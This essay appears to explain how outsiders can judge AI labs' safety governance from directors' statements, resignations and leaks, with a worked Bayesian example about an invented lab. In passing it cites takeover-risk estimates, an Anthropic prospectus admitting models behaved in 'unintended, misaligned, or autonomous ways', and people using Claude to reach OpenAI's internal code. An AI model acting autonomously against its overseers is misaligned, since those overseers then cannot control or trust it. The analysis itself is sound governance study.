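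When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, the company was using non-disparagement agreements that also forbade signatories to reveal that the agreements existed. After the agreements became public, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees who might have signed one, including Christiano, who was by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. It argued that people could hardly evaluate or regulate AI while a contract barred them from sharing criticism of a leading lab. It asked anyone who was free of such an agreement to say so, because if enough people did, the silence of the rest would suggest that they were still bound.

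Christiano did not publicly confirm that he had signed the standard agreement until September 2026, when a participant in the debate argued that his silence cast doubt on his willingness to blow the whistle. He explained at length why he had not mentioned it. He said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none, and he disputed another participant's account of what the contract meant in law and in practice. Someone who had shared the concern about whistleblowing found his reply reasonable.

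His lack of shares partly answers the critics, because OpenAI's main hold over former employees was their equity. But it also means he had less to lose than most by speaking. Most of the people OpenAI later released from these agreements seem to have made no public comment either. His silence is therefore weak evidence of how he would behave as a director, and his conduct since joining is a better guide.

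### Speaking as a private citizen

Christiano kept speaking publicly. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A week later he told a podcast that labs should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The host, Patel, said in his introduction that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

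That label means that the board has not approved the speaker's words. He still has inside knowledge that he must keep confidential, so listeners can't tell which of his opinions depend on it. In September he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control within a year. In November he said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The September figure also fits the November description, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. His view may therefore have changed less than the headlines implied, though a listener might suspect that he had seen something alarming in the boardroom.

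The reasons he gave came largely from outside OpenAI's boardroom, such as the speed of AI's recent progress in mathematics. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that he also complained that the companies hold the key information. He gave the example of three METR researchers who visited Anthropic and spent weeks reviewing private data. They reached a conclusion similar to his about how AI research was accelerating, but could not publish the results.

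The director's most useful remark for judging a lab was that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, he said they had reached the workplace messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code. The claim is specific enough for an investigator to check, and it embarrasses the company he oversees. Part of it was already public, because Patel mentioned researchers who had used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. An observer who knew of that case should not count it twice.

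Christiano also told Patel that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to notice when things began to go wrong. That would be a remarkable admission from a member of the SSC if he meant OpenAI, but "our" could equally refer to the whole industry, and he gave no example. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, but he did not say what anyone's position was.

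The lectures and the interview count against the prediction that a board seat would stop him from warning about AI. They are a weaker test of whether he would criticise OpenAI itself, because he discussed no decision by its managers or by his own committee.

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after them. His silence does not show that he was satisfied or idle, because he had used his powers before without announcing it at the time. In court that spring, he had described two formal requests to delay a model.

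### Opposite conclusions in The Economist

In May 2024, two former directors of OpenAI and two of their successors published opposite accounts of the company within a few days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the former directors, wrote in The Economist that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits. They stood by their decision to dismiss Sam Altman, cited what senior leaders had told them about his conduct, and thought his return to the board and the departure of safety staff were bad signs.

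Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims. They relied on the WilmerHale review, which they had overseen, and on their own experience. In about six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman highly forthcoming and on good terms with his managers.

All four had sat on OpenAI's board, and each pair had a decision to defend. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Altman had just lost his job over doubts about his candour and got it back, so in early 2024 he had an unusually strong reason to keep directors informed. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him and then stayed on the new board, could have compared the two periods, but he signed neither article.

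Praise for a chief executive's candour is also limited because a director can notice an omission only if she gets the information some other way, so an executive who conceals things successfully will also seem forthcoming. Taylor and Summers could reliably report that they had caught Altman in no serious omission. Their six months of close attention give that report some value, but much less than a finding that he had made none.

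Toner had complained on a podcast that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. OpenAI's other reply that week, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, was a statement based on comments by Taylor, who was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and cited the WilmerHale finding about the old board's motives. The statement did not directly address her complaint.

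A reader in 2024 could not have settled the dispute, but could have noticed which claims might be settled later. Nobody could test "highly forthcoming" the way they could test Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter, which concerned a specific event and date. She and McCauley later testified under oath that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT.

A director's silence is also easy to misread. According to Hetzner, the podcast contained Toner's first extensive remarks since the dismissal six months earlier. Anyone who had taken her silence that winter for acceptance of the new board's account would have been wrong.

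### Directors who leave quietly

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025. Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025) reported that he was leaving his public roles after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Without that explanation, an observer might have wondered whether Summers, who had defended Altman, had changed his mind about him.

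Holden Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board shows how little may become public even years later. He ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and held a board seat until 2021 as part of the arrangement. A person who later reviewed the grant's history said that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but was unsure what the law allowed anyone to share. Someone else recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to positive changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them.

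These recollections are some evidence that Karnofsky raised the subject of safety, but very little evidence that OpenAI became safer as a result, because nobody has named a decision that changed. Even the board's minutes might not settle whether it did, since they could record an unsuccessful objection from him but would probably omit a proposal that executives dropped because they expected him to object.

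The effect of the money is equally uncertain. Critics argued the grant might have sped up OpenAI's work. The person who had reviewed its history thought OpenAI would otherwise have raised money sooner, and hoped the grant had slowed things down. Both arguments depend on guesses about what OpenAI would have done without Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later worked there himself, so his verdict on OpenAI would not be neutral.

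### When a director's word should change an outsider's view

An outsider can apply a different rule to each case.

- When a director praises a lab, treat it as a statement by the company unless she names a decision, says what it cost and gives enough detail for someone else to confirm it. Kolter's testimony about the two delays nearly meets this standard, and would meet it if he gave the dates and reasons.

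- When a director criticises a lab, give the most weight to a specific, checkable claim that goes against her own interest. Christiano's remark about intruders is an example. If she is defending her own record or works for a competitor, rely on the documents and events she cites more than on her overall verdict.

- When a director says nothing, leave the estimate roughly where it was. The exception is a director who has regularly made a particular assurance, for instance that managers have never refused her a document, and then stops making it. Her silence is informative because she used to speak, and the first step is to ask her why she stopped.

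- When a director resigns without giving a reason, look for an ordinary explanation before assuming a dispute over safety. The resignation should count for much more if she cites a particular decision, or if several directors with no other connection leave within a few weeks. She will probably still owe the company confidentiality, so a short resignation letter is not a sign that she had little to say.

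## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Besides a director's word, an outsider usually has other evidence, such as a policy, a delayed model and several critical resignations, and these may support different conclusions. Juchli (2016) observed in *Combining evidence*, a doctoral thesis in forensic science, that experts regularly face collections of evidence, but that researchers knew far less about how to interpret a collection than a single item. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, researchers use Bayesian networks for complicated cases to map how the items depend on one another, but a case with four kinds of evidence, like this one, needs only multiplication and some care.

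### A question with a checkable answer

Two people could argue for years about whether Tarn, an invented lab, has a good safety culture. A more useful question is whether Tarn would postpone its next major launch by at least two weeks if the head of a safety team objected in writing. If the head of a safety team did object, both people would find out who was right.

The observer starts at even odds. She would do better to start from how often other labs postpone launches after such objections, but labs don't publish that rate.

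### A likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence

Tarn's published policy allows safety teams to object to a launch and forbids managers from punishing them for objecting. As in the earlier whistleblower example, 90% of labs that would postpone have such a policy, as do 75% of labs that would launch anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 1.2.

Last year Tarn released a model five weeks late and said a security test had found a fault. Of the labs that would postpone, 40% have a delay like this on their record, against 10% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 4. It would be higher if Tarn had not also been short of computing power at the time, because a lab that ignores its safety staff might have been just as late from the shortage and cited a security fault because it sounded better.

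Three senior safety researchers left Tarn this year and criticised it publicly. The chance that any one of them would do so in a year is 20% at a lab that would launch anyway and 10% at a lab that would postpone. People also leave good labs, sometimes after losing an argument in which they were wrong, so the second figure isn't zero. Each resignation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the view that Tarn would launch anyway.

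**The director's assurance.** A director said in an interview that Tarn's managers take objections seriously. As before, 30% of satisfied directors and 20% of worried ones praise their lab in a given year. If 70% of directors are satisfied at labs that would postpone, and 50% at the others, the chances of hearing praise are:

- at a lab that would postpone: (0.7 × 30%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 27%
- at a lab that would launch anyway: (0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 25%

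The ratio is 27 ÷ 25, or 1.08, which is almost worthless.

### Three resignations or one dispute

The observer can multiply the ratios for the resignations only if the resignations are independent, meaning that, at either type of lab, one does not make the next more likely. If the three researchers left for unrelated reasons, the resignations alone would move her from even odds to 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2) that Tarn would launch anyway, a probability of 89%. If all three left over one dispute, such as the cancellation of a shared project, the second and third resignations add almost nothing to the first, and the odds are about 2 to 1, or 67%.

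If she can't tell whether the three resignations were unrelated or came from a single dispute, she should stay close to the lower figure, because three unrelated resignations in one year are unlikely. The chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, at a lab that would launch anyway, and 0.1% at a lab that would postpone. Suppose a single dispute drives out all three researchers in 4% of years at the first type of lab and 2% at the second. The total chance of losing all three is then 4.8% at the first and 2.1% at the second, a ratio of about 2.3.

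She can now combine everything. The resignations count against a postponement, so their ratio is the other way up: 2.1 ÷ 4.8, or 0.44.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds that Tarn would postpone | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Published policy | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| Delayed release | 4 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| Three resignations | 0.44 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| Director's assurance | 1.08 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |

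Her answer is that Tarn would probably postpone the launch, with a probability of about 70%.

### Which assumptions drive the answer

She can test the result by changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Probability that Tarn would postpone |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| The resignations were independent | 39% |
| The resignations certainly reflect one dispute | 72% |
| The delay was clearly voluntary (ratio of 8) | 82% |
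| A public scandal forced the delay (ratio of 1.5) | 46% |
| She ignores the policy | 65% |
| She ignores the director | 68% |
| She starts at 25% | 43% |
| She starts at 75% | 87% |

The policy and the director's assurance hardly affect the judgement. If the director gave the five-week delay as her reason for confidence, the observer should ignore her assurance completely to avoid counting the delay twice. The starting point, the reason for the delay and the link between the resignations matter a great deal. An observer with a free afternoon should therefore phone one of the three researchers to ask what the argument was about instead of studying the policy.

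### Counting one leak several times

News coverage creates the same problem as the resignations. In November 2026, Axios reported the worries of unnamed staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least three other outlets carried the story. If the original report has a likelihood ratio of 2, a reader who starts at even odds and treats the four articles as independent will reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, when the evidence supports only 67%.

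A person who treats overlapping evidence as independent counts the shared part twice, an error that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. People may make this error even when they know about it. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several independent sources. This happened even right after they had said that independent sources were more believable.

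A reader can write down the original source of each claim and count each source once. A second outlet deserves extra weight only if it checked the claim or found another witness. The same rule applies to people who repeat themselves in different settings. Bloomberg Government reported Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever's testimony about Sam Altman at the 2026 trial, but they were the same two executives who had complained to OpenAI's directors in 2023, so they do not count as new sources.

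### Comparing labs with unequal exposure

The trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI produced hundreds of pieces of evidence in three weeks, including emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) noted that the trial put OpenAI's internal battles on record. Nobody has published a comparable collection from inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

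A damaging message is weaker evidence when a court has published thousands of words of a lab's private correspondence, because almost any company would have written something it regrets. Suppose publication on that scale reveals a damaging message at 95% of labs that would override their safety staff and at 70% of other labs. Such a message is then only about 1.4 times as likely at a lab that would override its staff. Among labs that have not been through a trial, a damaging message might become public at 10% of those that would override their staff and 3% of the others, which makes it about 3.3 times as likely.

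An absence of damaging messages counts in a lab's favour, but how much depends on whether there has been a trial. If a trial produced none, the ratio in the lab's favour would be 30 ÷ 5, or 6. If there has been no trial, it is 97 ÷ 90, or about 1.08. So Anthropic's cleaner public record on this point is very weak evidence that its executives behave better than OpenAI's.

Anthropic has also revealed a lot about itself by listing its shares. Its prospectus contains 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and in the first the company admits that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Reading a prospectus therefore can't replace reading what executives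 told one another in private.

Labs also differ in how much their staff lose by leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites an estimate that about 96% of Anthropic's employees held shares worth more than $1 million when the company went public. It also quotes a comment that very few had left and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. At such a company, a low number of resignations is weak evidence that staff are content, and a resignation that costs someone a fortune deserves more weight than usual.

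Comparisons between two labs are safest when they use evidence that exists for both, such as launch dates, safety frameworks and the time each lab took to warn the victims of an incident.

### Old testimony about a lab that has grown

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to its prospectus, as cited in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. The Information reported about 3,000 by May 2026, and Weinberg cites a prospectus figure of about 5,300 for September 2026. Even if nobody had left since December 2023, the people a witness knew then would make up less than 6% of the company in September 2026.

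A lab's growth since someone described its culture is a better guide to how outdated their testimony is than the time that has passed. Between May and September 2026, Anthropic added about 2,300 people, more than twice its workforce at the end of 2024.

An observer can discount old evidence by estimating the chance that the behaviour in question has stayed the same. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would have raised her estimate from 50% to 89% when it was fresh. If there is an even chance that the lab has changed so much that the evidence no longer applies, she should settle halfway between those figures, at about 69%, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.3. By the same method, a ratio of 2 falls to 1.4.

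Some testimony goes out of date faster than other testimony. Altman still runs OpenAI, so accounts of how he treated directors in 2023 have lost less value than accounts of how its engineering teams worked. Careful hiring can also preserve a culture. Dario Amodei told investors that Anthropic had been disciplined about rejecting talented people who did not fit its culture. This may be true, but he was selling shares at the time. An observer could learn more by comparing the accounts of people who joined in different years.

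### The objection of false precision

Many people distrust numbers like these. In a 2006 textbook on intelligence work, Mark Lowenthal asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction, when the analyst is relying on gut feeling for both. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they would imply "more rigor than we intend". Legal scholars have made similar criticisms of probability in court since the 1970s.

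Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether precise probabilities are useful by rounding 888,328 forecasts of world events, made by 1,832 people, to match the vaguer language that analysts use. Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", increased the average squared error by 31%. Rounding to three, such as low, medium and high confidence, increased it by 12%, and rounding to seven increased it by only 1–2%. The best forecasters lost more accuracy than the others from every kind of rounding.

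This is good evidence against describing a lab as simply "safe" or "unsafe", but it does not justify distinguishing 69% from 72% for Tarn. The forecasters' questions had clear answers that arrived after 76 days on average, whereas perhaps nobody will ever object to Tarn's next launch. The observer should report "about 70%", and add that the estimate falls to about 40% if the resignations were independent.

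The stronger reason to use numbers is that they expose disagreements. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were favourable. Two observers of Tarn could both say they had "some concerns" and not notice that one meant 39% and the other 72%. If they compared their figures, they would see that they disagreed only about why three people resigned, which they could investigate.

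Someone can still choose numbers to support a conclusion she already holds. Writing down each ratio before multiplying makes this harder, and so does asking a colleague who disagrees to choose her own ratios.

### What an applicant, a regulator and a director should do

The estimate for Tarn leaves a 31% chance that it would launch despite the objection. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

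act if the chance of a problem is above: cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* quotes William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Most decisions about a lab need much less certainty. The figures below for the harm of each error are again invented.

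| Decision | Relative cost of the mistakes | Act above | At 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant for a product job declines it | Equal | 50% | Accept the job |
| Applicant for a safety job declines it | Joining wrongly is twice as bad | 33% | Close, so ask more questions |
| Regulator requests launch records | Missing a problem is 20 times as bad | 5% | Request them |
| Regulator imposes a penalty | A wrongful penalty is 4 times as bad | 80% | Do not impose it yet |
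| Director interviews staff | Missing a problem is 50 times as bad | 2% | Interview them |
| Director votes to dismiss the chief executive | A wrongful dismissal is 9 times as bad | 90% | Do not dismiss |

A job applicant who accepts an offer can later resign, though this becomes harder as her shares gain value. Someone joining a safety team has more to lose than a product engineer, because she may be the person who objects to the next launch. She should ask to speak to one of the three researchers before she signs.

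A regulator can start with a step that takes few resources and use what it learns to decide on a more demanding one. It should also request the same records from labs that have had no scandals.

If the three resignations turned out to be independent, the chance that Tarn would launch anyway would rise from 31% to 61%. Both applicants should then decline, but the regulator and the director would make the same choices as before. A director has little reason to refine the estimate, because she can ask Tarn for every written objection to its past launches and see which ones caused a delay.
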